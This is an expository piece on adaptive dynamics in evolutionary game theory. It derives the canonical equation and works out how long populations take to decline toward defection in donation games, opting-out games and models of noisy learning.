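# Adaptive dynamics with rare and small mutations: where evolving populations settle and how fast they move toward defection

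## How the method works: residents, mutants and the equation for the speed of evolution

Adaptive dynamics is a method in evolutionary theory for working out how a heritable trait that varies by degrees, such as body size or readiness to cooperate, changes over many generations. It assumes that mutations are rare and that each one alters the trait only slightly. Under these assumptions, we can predict evolution by checking whether a slightly different individual would do better than the population around it, which often takes one line of algebra. Doing this for every value of the trait shows which direction evolution takes and where it can stop. With the mutation rate and the population size, we can also calculate how long it takes.

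The method came out of evolutionary game theory, the study of populations in which an individual's success depends on what the others do. In 1990 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund applied it to players who cooperate with a certain probability in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Josef Hofbauer and Sigmund stated the general idea in a short paper, *Adaptive dynamics and evolutionary stability*. The equation of motion was then a postulate, supported by the picture of a population climbing a hill of fitness. Dieckmann and Law (1996), in *The dynamical theory of coevolution*, derived it from the births, deaths and mutations of individuals, which showed the assumptions behind the equation and what determines the speed of evolution. Hans Metz and colleagues published a geometrical account of the same process that year.

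### The donation game and the rare mutant

In the donation game, two players each decide whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b > c > 0. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player cooperates, the defector earns b and the cooperator loses c. A player earns c more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The game is therefore a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma.

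Let the trait x be the probability of cooperating, anywhere from 0 to 1, and let offspring inherit it from a single parent. A player with trait y who meets a player with trait x earns bx − cy on average. Almost everyone has the same trait, the resident x. Now and then a birth produces a mutant with trait y. While mutants are rare they meet only residents, and so do the residents themselves. The mutant's payoff advantage, its invasion fitness, is

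f(y, x) = (bx − cy) − (bx − cx) = −c(y − x).

The benefit b drops out because mutant and resident receive the same help from their neighbours. In ecological models, where population size can change, invasion fitness is the growth rate of a rare mutant in an environment that the residents have brought to equilibrium. A resident among residents has no advantage or disadvantage, so f(x, x) = 0 in every model of this kind.

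The selection gradient g(x) is the slope of f in the mutant's trait y, taken at y = x. The trait rises when g(x) is positive, because mutants slightly above the resident have the advantage, and falls when g(x) is negative. In the donation game, g(x) = −c at every x.

### What "rare" and "small" buy

The descendants of a favoured mutant take a time that grows with the logarithm of N to fill a population of N individuals. New mutants appear about once every 1/(Nμ) units of time, where μ is the mutation probability per birth. Bovier and Kraut (2026) explain in *Stochastic individual-based models* that if μ is far below 1/(N ln N), each contest between a mutant and the residents ends before the next begins. The population then consists of a single type at almost any moment, so one number, the resident trait, describes it. Its evolution is a series of completed replacements, called a trait substitution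 sequence.

Paul (2023), in *The canonical equation of adaptive dynamics in individual-based models*, gives a small example of what happens when mutations are not rare. Three traits, 0, 1 and 2, have birth rates 1, 2 and 3, and a mutation moves an individual to a neighbouring trait. If mutations are frequent, trait 1 produces mutants of trait 2 while it is still spreading, and their growth advantage over trait 0 is twice that of trait 1. If the third birth rate is raised to 9, trait 2 may take over before trait 1 has ever been the resident. Predicting the path would then require following the numbers of all the types at once. Metz conceded, in an essay that Bovier and Kraut quote, that the separation of timescales "holds good only rather rarely", but defended it as a fair approximation for people who look at evolution coarsely enough.

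Small mutations buy something else. If y is close to x, the invasion fitness is nearly a straight line,

f(y, x) ≈ g(x)(y − x),

and with the roles reversed the advantage changes sign: a few remaining residents among mutants have fitness f(x, y) ≈ −g(x)(y − x). A mutant that can invade therefore goes on to replace the resident, at least where the gradient is not close to zero. Jacobs (2020), in *Strategy dynamics*, analysed the standard Lotka–Volterra equations for competing populations and found that substitution is the rule there, while lasting coexistence between a mutant and its parent type generally needs a gradient near zero. Small steps also make the path smooth, because a great many tiny replacements add up to something that looks like continuous motion.

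### Where a population settles

The trait can come to rest at the edge of its range or inside it, and the tests differ.

A population at an edge stays there if the gradient points outward. At x = 0, g(0) must be negative, so that the only possible mutants, which have higher traits, do worse. At x = 1, the gradient must be positive. The gradient does not have to be zero at either edge, which matters a good deal for the timing.

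Inside its range, the trait can stop evolving only at a singular strategy, a value z with g(z) = 0. Nearby populations on both sides move toward z if g is positive just below it and negative just above. This usually means that the slope of g is negative at z, and z is then convergence stable. Whether a population stays at z depends on a second condition. With residents at z, the invasion fitness f(y, z) is flat at y = z, so if its second derivative in y is negative there, every similar mutant does worse than the residents and z is locally evolutionarily stable. Nearby populations move to and stay at a strategy that meets both conditions, which the glossary of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics*, a 2013 introduction to the field, lists as a "continuously stable strategy".

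The two properties are independent. A singular strategy can attract evolution and still be open to invasion from both sides, in which case the population may split into two diverging types (evolutionary branching). Hofbauer and Sigmund used the name "Garden of Eden" for a strategy that no mutant can invade but that no nearby population evolves toward. Older game theorists tested only whether a strategy could be invaded, so they could not distinguish a Garden of Eden from a real endpoint. A singular strategy that has neither property repels nearby populations, so those above it evolve upward and those below it evolve downward.

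The donation game has no singular strategy, because its gradient is −c throughout. A model that Paul takes from earlier work on speciation shows both tests in action. The trait runs from −2 to 2. The birth rate is highest at 0 and falls away on both sides as a bell curve with variance v. Individuals compete for resources, and competition weakens as their traits differ, as a bell curve with variance w. The selection gradient works out as

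g(x) = −(x/v) exp(−x²/2v),

which is zero at x = 0 and slopes downward there. The optimum at 0 is thus convergence stable whatever the two widths. The curvature of invasion fitness at 0 is 1/w − 1/v, so 0 is evolutionarily stable only if w is larger than v. When competition is narrower than the birth curve, a mutant a little off the optimum escapes more competition than it loses in births, and the population that has just converged on 0 becomes open to invasion.

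A pairwise invasibility plot shows all of this. The horizontal axis gives the resident's trait, the vertical axis gives the mutant's, and shading marks the points where the mutant's invasion fitness is positive. Fitness is zero along the diagonal, where mutant and resident are identical. We can follow evolution by starting at a resident value on the diagonal and checking the points just above and below it. If the point below is shaded, a slightly smaller trait invades and becomes the new resident, and we repeat the check from there. In the donation game, every point below the diagonal is shaded and no point above it is, so the trait falls in small steps to x = 0.

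A singular strategy z appears where a second boundary of the shaded region crosses the diagonal. It is convergence stable if the shading next to the diagonal lies above it to the left of the crossing and below it to the right. It is evolutionarily stable if the vertical line through the crossing, which holds all the mutants that residents at z could face, is blank just above and just below the crossing. The horizontal line through the same point shows whether z, as a rare mutant, could invade its neighbours. *Evolutionary singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) uses this property and the two stability tests to classify singular strategies fully. The plot shows only the sign of invasion fitness, so it gives no information about time.

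### Two meanings of "absorbing"

A strategy is absorbing if evolution, treated as a deterministic process, stops there for good because no nearby mutant can invade. Bovier and Kraut state that the substitution process is absorbed in any equilibrium where every mutant that a single mutation can produce has invasion fitness of zero or less. A mutant two mutations away might still be able to invade, so a strategy counts as absorbing only for the kind of mutation the model allows.

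"Absorbing" has a different meaning within a repeated game. Suppose two players each cooperate only if the other cooperated in the previous round, and neither ever makes a mistake. Once both have defected, they defect in every later round, so mutual defection is an absorbing round outcome. This describes a single encounter between two players and doesn't determine whether the population's strategy is still evolving. A population may also stop evolving at an absorbing strategy whose users keep switching between cooperation and defection.

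### The canonical equation

Dieckmann and Law calculated the speed of evolution by multiplying how often a mutant of a given size appears, how likely it is to survive, and how far it moves the trait.

Let β be the birth rate of a resident. The N residents together produce βN births per unit of time, of which a fraction μ are mutants. Write s = y − x for the size of the mutation and M(s) for its probability distribution, which is symmetric around zero with variance σ². Mutants with step s then appear at the rate

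μ β N M(s).

Most of them die out, even those with an advantage, because a lineage that starts from one individual can end by bad luck. For a lineage with constant birth and death rates the chance of escaping this early extinction is 1 minus the ratio of death rate to birth rate. A mutant with birth rate 1 and death rate 0.999 has one chance in a thousand. Since invasion fitness is the birth rate minus the death rate, the chance equals f divided by the mutant's birth rate, and for small steps this is close to

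g(x) s / β

if g(x) s is positive. It is zero otherwise. In a large population a disadvantageous mutant has no prospect of taking over.

A successful mutant shifts the resident trait by s. The expected speed is therefore the sum, over the favoured mutants only, of step times arrival rate times survival chance:

dx/dt = ∫ s · μ β N M(s) · g(x) s / β ds = μ N g(x) ∫ s² M(s) ds.

The birth rate has cancelled. The remaining integral would equal the variance σ² if it ran over all mutations, but it runs over one side, above zero when g is positive and below zero when g is negative. As the distribution is symmetric, either side contributes exactly half. The result is the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics:

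dx/dt = k g(x), with k = ½ μ σ² N.

The equation uses the variance of mutation sizes rather than the average size because a larger mutation moves the trait further and is also more likely to survive.

Using payoffs in this scheme requires choosing how much one unit of payoff adds to the growth rate. The simplest convention sets the birth rate to 1, so that time is measured in average lifetimes, and lets one unit of payoff add one unit to the growth rate. Any other conversion factor multiplies g by a constant, which changes the speed of evolution but not its endpoint.

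In an invented example, a population has 10,000 individuals, a mutation probability of one in a million per birth, mutations that move the trait up or down by 0.01, and a gradient of −0.1. A mutant appears once every 100 lifetimes. Half of the mutants go in the favoured direction, and each of those survives with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so a replacement happens about once every 200,000 lifetimes. Moving the trait from 0.75 to 0.25 takes 50 replacements, or ten million lifetimes. The equation gives the same answer. With k = 5 × 10⁻⁷, the speed is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per lifetime, so the trait takes ten million lifetimes to move by 0.5.

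The equation describes an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the process, and any single population can deviate from it. Dieckmann and Law point out that even the average is approximate, because the mean speed of populations at different positions is generally not the speed at their mean position. The error is small while the populations stay close together, but it is serious near a boundary between two basins of attraction, where ten of their simulated populations that started from the same point split permanently into two groups.

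They also calculated corrections for mutations of finite size. Such mutations can shift the resting points slightly, and they markedly slow evolution near an evolutionarily stable singular strategy z. Suppose the population's distance d from z is already smaller than a typical mutation. A mutant that moves modestly toward z has an advantage, but one that overshoots too far does worse than the resident. The range of favoured mutations therefore narrows in proportion to d, and fewer than half of all mutants are favoured, whereas the derivation assumed half. The gradient contributes one factor of d and the integral of s² over the narrowed range contributes three more, so the speed falls as d⁴. The remaining distance then shrinks as time to the power −1/3, far more slowly than the exponential approach given by the canonical equation. In their simulations of an evolving predator, the fitted exponent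 was −0.3154. Near a singular strategy that mutants can invade, finite steps instead raise the speed to about double the canonical value.

### From speed to transit time

If the trait moves at speed k|g(x)|, it needs a time of dx/(k|g(x)|) to cross a short stretch dx. The transit time between two values a and b, with no singular strategy between them, is the sum over all the stretches:

T = ∫ dx / (k |g(x)|), taken from the lower value to the higher.

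Where g is a hundred times weaker, each unit of distance takes a hundred times longer, so a short stretch where g is small can account for most of the total time. If the gradient still points outward at an edge, the population's speed stays above zero and it reaches the edge in finite time. Near an interior singular strategy z, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance, so the travel-time integral grows without limit and the smooth path approaches z without reaching it.

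The integral can be used to calculate how long evolution takes in Paul's model of competition. He started the population at −2, with v = 1.8 and w = 1.5, and let each mutation change the trait by 0.01. In his rescaled time units, where k is 1, the population takes 10.9 units to get from −2 to within 0.01 of the optimum. It covers the first half of the distance, from −2 to −1, in 2.3 units, but takes 4.1 units to go from −0.1 to −0.01, which is less than a twentieth of the distance. In his simulation, the sequence of residents stayed within one mutational step of the canonical equation's solution until it came near the optimum, after about 100,000 unscaled units, or 10 rescaled ones.

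For a single trait, the sign of g determines where the population settles, while the rate factor k and the size of g determine how fast it gets there. Doubling the population size or the mutation probability halves every transit time but does not change the endpoints, provided g does not depend on population size. A change in costs or benefits acts through g, so it may alter the speed, the endpoint or both.

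The separation is less clear when two traits evolve together. Each trait has its own gradient, and the variances and covariances of the mutations determine how the gradients combine. If a mutation that raises one trait tends to raise the other, the evolutionary path bends away from the direction of steepest advantage. Dieckmann and Law warn that when several species evolve together, the pattern of mutation can also affect where evolution ends.

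### What later theorems prove

The 1996 derivation was informal, but mathematicians have since proved most of it for populations of individuals that reproduce, die and compete at random. Nicolas Champagnat proved in 2006 that such a population follows a trait substitution sequence as N grows and μ shrinks, if μ stays well below 1/(N ln N). Mutations also can't be too rare, or the population could die out by chance before the next one appears. In 2011 Champagnat and Sylvie Méléard showed that if the mutational steps are then made to shrink, the sequence approaches the canonical equation on a timescale of 1/(Nμσ²).

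Taking the limits one after the other is convenient, but it does not show how small μ and σ must be for a population of a given size. Martina Baar, Anton Bovier and Champagnat solved this problem in 2017 by taking all the limits together. Bovier and Kraut set out the conditions. The mutational step σ must be well above 1/√N, because chance fluctuations in the number of residents are of that relative size and would otherwise outweigh a mutant's small advantage. The mutation probability μ must be well below σ/(N ln N), so that successful mutants never overlap along the path.

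These conditions are demanding if read as rough inequalities. The invented population of 10,000 above fails both, because its step of 0.01 equals 1/√N and its mutation probability is about nine times σ/(N ln N). The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the equation holds for such a population, though it may still hold. Bovier and Kraut regard it as an open question whether a weaker condition on the step size would be enough, and the fluctuations that motivate the current condition are absent from game models that hold the population size fixed.

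Sexual reproduction raises a separate difficulty because offspring mix the genes of two parents. In *A rigorous model study of the adaptative dynamics of Mendelian diploids*, Collet, Méléard and Metz (2011) modelled organisms that carry two copies of each gene, with a single gene controlling the trait. They proved that the population jumps between states in which every individual carries two copies of the same variant, and that small mutations again lead to a canonical equation. The proof does not cover traits that depend on many genes.

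Paul's theorem of 2023 drops the requirement that mutations be so rare. He set the mutation probability to N to the power −α, with α between 0 and 1, so that a large population produces new mutants all the time. He then let N grow, let α approach 1 and finally let the steps shrink. For a single trait the canonical equation kept its form, so evolution leads to the same place. Its speed is still proportional to the gradient, but for a different reason. When mutations are rare, a stronger gradient speeds up evolution by giving each mutant a better chance of survival. In Paul's setting the next mutant is always present already, and a stronger gradient shortens the time it needs to outgrow the resident. This changes the rate factor, which in ordinary time is the squared step divided by ln N, so extra mutations no longer speed up evolution and a larger population slightly slows it.

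Paul found a larger departure with two traits. Mutations in his model alter one trait at a time, and the trait with the steeper gradient evolves alone until the two gradients are equal. The population may then follow the line where the gradients are equal, with replacements alternating between the traits. Where that line runs at 45 degrees, each trait evolves at half the speed it would alone. The path is smooth except at corners, where one regime gives way to the next.

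Branching is the least settled part of the method. The tests for it have been proved when the limits are taken in sequence, but when they are taken together, Bovier and Kraut offer only conjectures about when a population splits and how long it waits. They estimate that a population takes a time of order ln(1/σ)/(Nμσ²) to come within one mutational step of a singular strategy. Stopping the transit-time integral a distance σ short of the endpoint gives the same estimate.

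## The one-shot donation game: a steady decline to full defection

The selection gradient of the one-shot donation game is −c at every level of cooperation, so the canonical equation reduces to

dx/dt = −kc.

The probability of cooperating falls by the same amount in every generation. A population that starts at x₀ follows x(t) = x₀ − kct and reaches zero at time x₀/(kc). It stays there because full defection is an absorbing strategy. No other strategy in this game is absorbing, since at any higher x a slightly less cooperative mutant can invade.

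In an infinite population, the benefit b drops out of the gradient, so it has no effect on the speed of the decline. The average payoff is (b − c)x, so b does affect how much the population loses as x falls to zero. In a finite population, b also has a very small effect on the speed, because residents sometimes meet the mutant but the mutant never meets itself. With a single mutant, this adds b/(N − 1) to the effective cost, which is less than 0.0001 if b is 0.9 and N is 10,000.

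The trait can also be an amount. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) defines a continuous donation game in which a player chooses a degree of cooperation between 0 and 1, pays that fraction of c and gives that fraction of b. The payoffs are the same as before, and so is the decline. *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* allows costs and benefits to be curved functions of the investment. Cooperation still falls to zero from any starting level if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but the path is no longer straight. For a cost function C(x) the gradient is −C′(x), so if the cost grows with the square of the investment, the speed of the decline is proportional to x. The path can also curve if the trait controls cooperation only indirectly.

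Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations*, studied players on a network who pay into shared pots. When the return is proportional to the total investment, the gradient is again a constant, so there is no singular strategy and investment must go to one end of its range. In their simulated population of 10,000, investment declined gradually to zero when the benefit-to-cost ratio was below a threshold that depends on group size. About 100 mutants appeared per generation, far too many for replacements to happen one at a time. The simulations therefore support the predicted direction and endpoint but do not test the timing in the rare-mutation limit.

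### A worked example

Take a population of 10,000 with a mutation probability of 0.00001 per birth, normally distributed mutations with a standard deviation of 0.01, and a cost of 0.1. The birth rate is 1, so one unit of time is one generation. Then

k = ½ × 0.00001 × 0.01² × 10,000 = 0.000005,

and x falls by kc = 0.0000005 per generation. The whole decline from 1 to 0 takes two million generations. For bacteria that divide once an hour this is about 230 years, and for a species with a generation time of 25 years it is 50 million years.

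The decline involves about 80 replacements. We can estimate this from the arrival and survival rates that Dieckmann and Law used to derive the equation. A mutant appears once every ten generations, so 200,000 appear during the decline, and half of them cooperate less than the residents. A mutant that lowers the trait by s survives with probability cs. The average size of a mutation is 0.798 standard deviations, or about 0.008, so the average chance of survival is about 0.0008. Multiplying this by 100,000 gives the total of 80.

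The same number of steps follows from the distance, without using time, cost or population size. Successful steps are larger on average than mutations in general, because a mutant's chance of survival is proportional to the size of its step. Their mean size is the variance of the mutations divided by the mean size of a mutation, or 1.253 standard deviations, which is 0.0125. It therefore takes 80 successful steps to cover a distance of 1.

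The decline takes about eighty replacements, and their waiting times and step sizes vary, so the total time has a standard deviation of about 250,000 generations, an eighth of the mean. Replacements also sometimes overlap. Successful mutants arise 25,000 generations apart on average, and a mutant with a typical advantage of 0.00125 needs roughly 5,000 generations to take over. The theory requires the mutation probability to be far below 1/(N ln N), but in this example it is close to that value. When two advantageous lineages spread at once, they compete and one may be lost, so the real decline would probably be somewhat slower than the equation predicts.

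### Three units of time

Suppose we want to know how long the population spends at intermediate cooperation, between x = 0.75 and x = 0.25. Because the speed is constant, this takes half as long as the full decline. The effect of the cost depends on the unit in which we measure the time:

| Cost c | Generations | Mutations arising | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 40 |
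| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 500,000 | 50,000 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 40 |

Doubling the cost halves the number of generations and the number of mutations, but the number of replacements stays the same. A higher cost makes each favoured mutant more likely to survive, so successful mutants come more often, but it does not change the distribution of their steps.

Generations are the right unit for comparing evolution with processes that have their own timescale, such as a changing environment or an experiment of a given length. They are also the hardest unit to use, because the estimated time depends on the population size and the mutation probability, which are often poorly known.

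Both of those quantities cancel when we measure time in mutations. Moving a distance d takes 2d/(cσ²) mutations, where σ is the standard deviation of mutation size, whether they arise slowly in a small population or quickly in a large one. This unit is therefore useful for isolating the strength of selection and for simulations that introduce one mutant at a time.

The number of replacements is d/(1.253σ), which depends only on the distance and the size of mutations. It is a good measure of how finely the path is divided, and so of how well a smooth curve can describe it. It can't be used to study the effect of costs because it doesn't depend on them. If we recorded a simulation only when the resident changed, a population facing a cost of 0.4 would appear to spend just as long at intermediate cooperation as one facing a cost of 0.05.

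Counts of mutations are comparable only if the mutants come from similar distributions. LaPorte and Nowak studied repeated games using a process that draws each challenger at random from the whole range of strategies. In the basic version, apart from some noise, the challenger takes over if it earns more against the residents than they earn against each other, however small the difference. If we apply this rule without the noise to the one-shot game, starting at x = 1, the population faces an average of only 2.7 challengers while x is between 0.75 and 0.25, compared with 100,000 small mutations when c is 0.1. The size of the cost has no effect under this rule, because any advantage is enough for the challenger to take over.

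If mutants are common as well as very different from the residents, there may be no series of replacements to count. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated repeated games under these conditions and measured how long the population spent in each of three states, defined by its average cooperation. The population entered the cooperative state when the average rose above 0.9 and left it when the average fell below 0.7. It entered the defective state when the average fell below 0.1 and left it when the average rose above 0.3. Everything else counted as intermediate. The gap between the entry and exit thresholds prevents small fluctuations from registering as repeated entries and exits. These dwell times are meaningful for a mixed population, but they depend on the thresholds, so they should not be compared directly with a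 transit time between 0.75 and 0.25.

### If the population shrinks as cooperation declines

So far the population size has been fixed. In many organisms cooperation provides food or protection, and a population that cooperates less supports fewer individuals. Suppose that N is proportional to x, with 10,000 individuals at full cooperation. The rate factor is then also proportional to x, and the canonical equation becomes

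dx/dt = −k₁cx,

where k₁ is the rate factor at x = 1. The solution is an exponential decline, x(t) = x₀ exp(−k₁ct), with a half-life of about 1.4 million generations in the example.

At first the decline is only slightly slower, with the trait taking 575,000 generations to fall from 1 to 0.75, compared with 500,000 at constant population size. It then takes 2.2 million generations to fall from 0.75 to 0.25, more than twice as long as at constant size, and 6.4 million to fall from 0.25 to 0.01, compared with less than half a million. The trait still declines linearly with the number of mutations, because a mutant has the same chance of success at low x as at high x. The fall from 0.75 to 0.25 takes 100,000 mutations whether or not population size is constant, but it takes more generations when the population shrinks because mutations arise less often.

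The exponential curve never reaches zero, but a real population would not follow it indefinitely. Below about 800 individuals, or x = 0.08, the typical advantage of a successful mutant is smaller than 1/N, and chance has more influence than selection. At x = 0.01 only 100 individuals are left, few enough for an accident to wipe them out. Dieckmann and Law's equation allows population size to depend on the trait, so evolution can stop either because the selection gradient reaches zero or because the population goes extinct. In one version of their predator–prey model, both species evolve to a boundary where the predator dies out.

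In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) showed experimentally that the loss of cooperation can destroy a population. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in a chemostat, a vessel with a continuous supply of fresh medium. The cells had to digest protein outside their bodies with enzymes whose products all of them could use. Populations of only enzyme producers stayed dense, but cheats could cause a collapse. Because the cheats contributed nothing, each lineage lost cooperation in one large step. The experiment therefore supports the link between cooperation and population size but provides little evidence about the slow exponential decline that small mutations would produce.

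### The last steps before zero

Even with a constant population size, the decline is no longer linear close to the boundary. A normally distributed mutation from x = 0.01 would often produce a negative probability of cooperating, so a model needs a rule for such cases.

One possibility is to discard mutants with negative x. The gradient is still −c, but the largest downward steps, which contribute most to the speed, are no longer available. In the example, the expected speed is 97% of its normal value at x = 0.03, 74% at 0.02 and 20% at 0.01. Closer to zero, it falls as x³, rather than as the fourth power seen near an evolutionarily stable singular strategy, because the gradient does not shrink to zero here. The expected path then shrinks as time to the power −½ and never reaches zero. At x = 0.001, the average wait for the next successful mutant is about five million generations, longer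 than the whole decline up to that point.

The other common rule sets every impossible value to zero. A mutation that overshoots zero then produces a full defector, so the population can reach zero in a single replacement. At x = 0.01, the next successful mutant arrives after about 32,000 generations on average, and half the time it is a full defector. The wait is longer if an earlier replacement left the population very close to zero, because even a full defector has hardly any advantage there.

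Either way, the affected stretch is only two or three mutational steps wide and shrinks as the mutations get smaller. The result x₀/(kc) is exact only in the limit of infinitely small mutations. For a simulation with finite steps, it is safer to measure the time to a small positive value, such as 0.05, than the time to zero.

### Players who can stay out of the game

The decline takes a different course if players can avoid the game. Ginsberg and Fu (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Public Goods Games with Stochastic Opting-Out*, let the tendency to opt out evolve alongside the tendency to cooperate. Each of two invited players stays away with probability u, and a player who turns up cooperates with probability x. A cooperator puts one unit into a pot, the pot grows by a factor r, and the players split it equally. Anyone who stays away or finds no partner receives a fixed payoff L.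 For r between 1 and 2, this is a donation game with b = r/2 and c = 1 − r/2.

Ginsberg and Fu worked out the direction of evolution from a single mutant's chance of taking over. In a large population, and with equal and independent mutations in both traits, their result corresponds to

dx/dt = −kc(1 − u)²

du/dt = k(1 − u)[L − (b − c)x].

A cooperator pays the cost only if both players take part, which happens with probability (1 − u)², so if players opt out half the time, cooperation declines at a quarter of its usual speed. In the second equation, selection favours taking part when the average payoff of a game exceeds the payoff for opting out, which happens when x is above L/(b − c). Below that threshold, selection favours opting out.

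Suppose that c = 0.1, b = 0.9 and L = 0.2, with k as before, and that everyone starts out participating and cooperating. For 1.5 million generations the population follows the familiar straight line, until x reaches 0.25. Then opting out begins to spread. From this point on, the two equations keep the quantity

Lx − ½(b − c)x² − ½c(1 − u)²

constant, so we can calculate where the path leads. Cooperation reaches zero when players are staying away 29% of the time. There is then nothing to gain from playing, and u rises toward 1. The population ends in full defection and non-participation, which is the outcome that Ginsberg and Fu single out as the only evolutionarily stable one.

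With L = 0.4, players start to leave earlier, at x = 0.5, and games become rare before cooperation disappears. The population approaches complete non-participation with x still at about 0.15. This happens whenever L² is greater than c(b − c). Cooperativity has no effect while nobody plays, so selection no longer acts on it. Ginsberg and Fu point out that it can drift upward by chance and, once above L/(b − c), allow participation to return.

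The prediction depends on the game being played in pairs. In *Unchecked strategy diversification and collapse in continuous voluntary public good games*, Sasaki, Brännström and colleagues (2015) modelled a game that invites five players at a time, with r = 3 and L = 1. When many of them stay away, the groups that form are small. A contributor gets back r divided by the group size for each unit invested, which is 1.5 in a group of two but 0.6 in a group of five. Investing more therefore raises a player's payoff once participation falls below about 54%. This can't happen in a two-player game with r below 2, because no group is smaller than a pair.

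Evolution in the larger groups therefore cycles. Low participation favours investment, high investment favours participation, and high participation makes it profitable to invest less. In one simulation of 10,000 individuals, the population cycled for about 70,000 steps and then came close to the central point, where investment is 0.5 and participation 54%. Selection there was so weak that the individuals' strategies spread widely. Eventually the spread narrowed and the cycles began again.

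## Noisy learners in the prisoner's dilemma: a decline that slows but never ends

The linear decline in the one-shot donation game depends on the assumption that players inherit their probability of cooperating and that mutations change it by small steps. But many animals, and certainly people, adjust their behaviour when they see which actions bring higher payoffs, and what they inherit may be a way of learning. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) let payoff sensitivity evolve, which is how reliably a player switches to the action with the higher payoff. In the donation game, rising sensitivity again moves the population toward full defection, but the population slows down and never reaches it.

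### Learning is fast, evolution is slow

Two players face the same one-shot game many times, and each keeps to one action, cooperation or defection, until there is a reason to change. At every step, chance picks one of them to reconsider. That player compares the current payoff with what the other action would have earned against the co-player's present action, and switches with probability

1/(1 + exp(−s × gain)),

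where s is the player's sensitivity and the gain is negative if switching would reduce the payoff. A player with s = 0 tosses a coin. With s = 2, a player makes a switch that gains one unit 88% of the time and a switch that loses one unit 12% of the time. As s grows, mistakes become rare. The rule is known as introspection dynamics, because players consider only their own payoffs and never copy anyone.

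Over many steps, a pair spends a predictable share of its time in each of the four combinations of actions. A player's fitness is its average payoff over those combinations. Sensitivity stays fixed for life, and offspring inherit it with occasional small mutations. Learning finishes long before the population evolves, so we can treat sensitivity like any other inherited trait. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009) presented an earlier lattice model in which noise levels and strategies change together. Couto and colleagues point out that players in such a model have no lasting differences in how they learn, so it can't be used to test whether sharper learners do better in the long run.

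### Sharper learning does not always pay

In most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity keeps rising forever, because a more sensitive learner is better at finding the profitable action. Couto and colleagues compared sensitivities of 2 and 5 and found that the more sensitive player defects more often and earns more against either type of co-player. In their main example, a mutant can invade if and only if it is more sensitive than the residents. The average payoff therefore falls as everyone gets better at choosing defection.

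They also simulated 10,000 individuals starting from a sensitivity of zero, and sensitivity kept rising as predicted. But the simulations had about 50 mutants per generation, so they do not test the predicted timing.

The outcome is different in the snowdrift game, where a player does best by doing the opposite of the co-player, and each would rather be the one who defects. In Couto and colleagues' example, each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and nothing from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.1. A lone cooperator who defects loses only 0.1, so a noisy player with a sensitivity of 2 makes this mistake 45% of the time. A sensitive co-player will then probably respond to the mutual defection by cooperating, which leaves the noisy player as the lone defector. The noisy player is less likely to give up that position, because switching back to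 cooperation would lower its payoff by 0.5. AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *When ‘sloppy’ decisions are actually smart*, compares this to a shared office kitchen, where the people who care less about a dirty sink leave it to those who care more.

In this example, sensitivity rises from zero and stops at 5.58, where neither a noisier nor a sharper learner can invade. At that value, two residents are in one of the game's two equilibria about 76% of the time, according to the paper's formula for equally sensitive players.

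In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other, and mutual cooperation gives both a higher payoff than mutual defection. The example population evolves to a sensitivity of 3.01, which meets the condition for branching, and then splits into a highly sensitive group and a group that chooses almost at random. Two sensitive players spend most of their time in mutual defection. A sensitive player does better with a near-random partner, because the partner sometimes tries cooperation and the sensitive player follows. Couto and colleagues found branching only where defection is the safer choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

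The mathematics is most convenient for pairs of players and introspection dynamics, but three-player public goods games produced the same three outcomes. Under each of four other learning rules, sensitivity also settled at a finite value in some games, though the invasion plots could look quite different.

### The donation game, worked out

We derived the equations and transit times below for the donation game by applying the canonical equation to Couto and colleagues' model. Their paper does not report them.

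In this game, switching from cooperation to defection always gains c, and switching back always loses c. A defector who reconsiders therefore switches to cooperation with probability 1/(1 + exp(cs)). A cooperator who reconsiders stays with cooperation with exactly the same probability. So whatever the two players were doing, the next action is cooperation with probability

y = 1/(1 + exp(cs)).

Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, prove that in the long run each player cooperates with this probability independently of the other, even if their sensitivities differ. The proof requires the gain from defecting to be the same against a cooperator as against a defector, a condition that most other prisoner's dilemmas do not meet.

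A mutant with sensitivity s′ among residents with sensitivity s earns by(s) − cy(s′) on average. Its invasion fitness is

f(s′, s) = −c[y(s′) − y(s)].

This is the formula for the ordinary donation game, with cooperation now a function of sensitivity. Cooperation falls as sensitivity rises, at the rate dy/ds = −cy(1 − y), so the selection gradient is c²y(1 − y) and the canonical equation becomes

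ds/dt = kc²y(1 − y).

The rate factor k now contains the variance of mutations in sensitivity. To find the speed at which cooperation declines, we multiply by dy/ds:

dy/dt = −kc³y²(1 − y)².

The gradient is positive at every finite sensitivity, so there is no singular strategy and no absorbing one. Full defection would require infinite sensitivity. A population that starts at s = 0 reaches sensitivity s at a time t given by

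kc³t = 2cs + exp(cs) − exp(−cs).

After a long time the growing exponential dominates, so sensitivity increases only as the logarithm of time and cooperation is close to 1/(kc³t).

The model starts with cooperation at 0.5, not at 1, because cooperation above 0.5 would require a negative sensitivity, meaning a preference for the worse action. Integrating 1/(kc³y²(1 − y)²) gives a transit time of 13.3/(kc³) from 0.5 to 0.1, 95/(kc³) from 0.1 to 0.01, and 905/(kc³) from 0.01 to 0.001. The second stretch therefore takes about seven times as long as the first. When cooperation itself mutates, the second stretch takes less than a quarter as long as the first, because the speed is constant and the distance is shorter.

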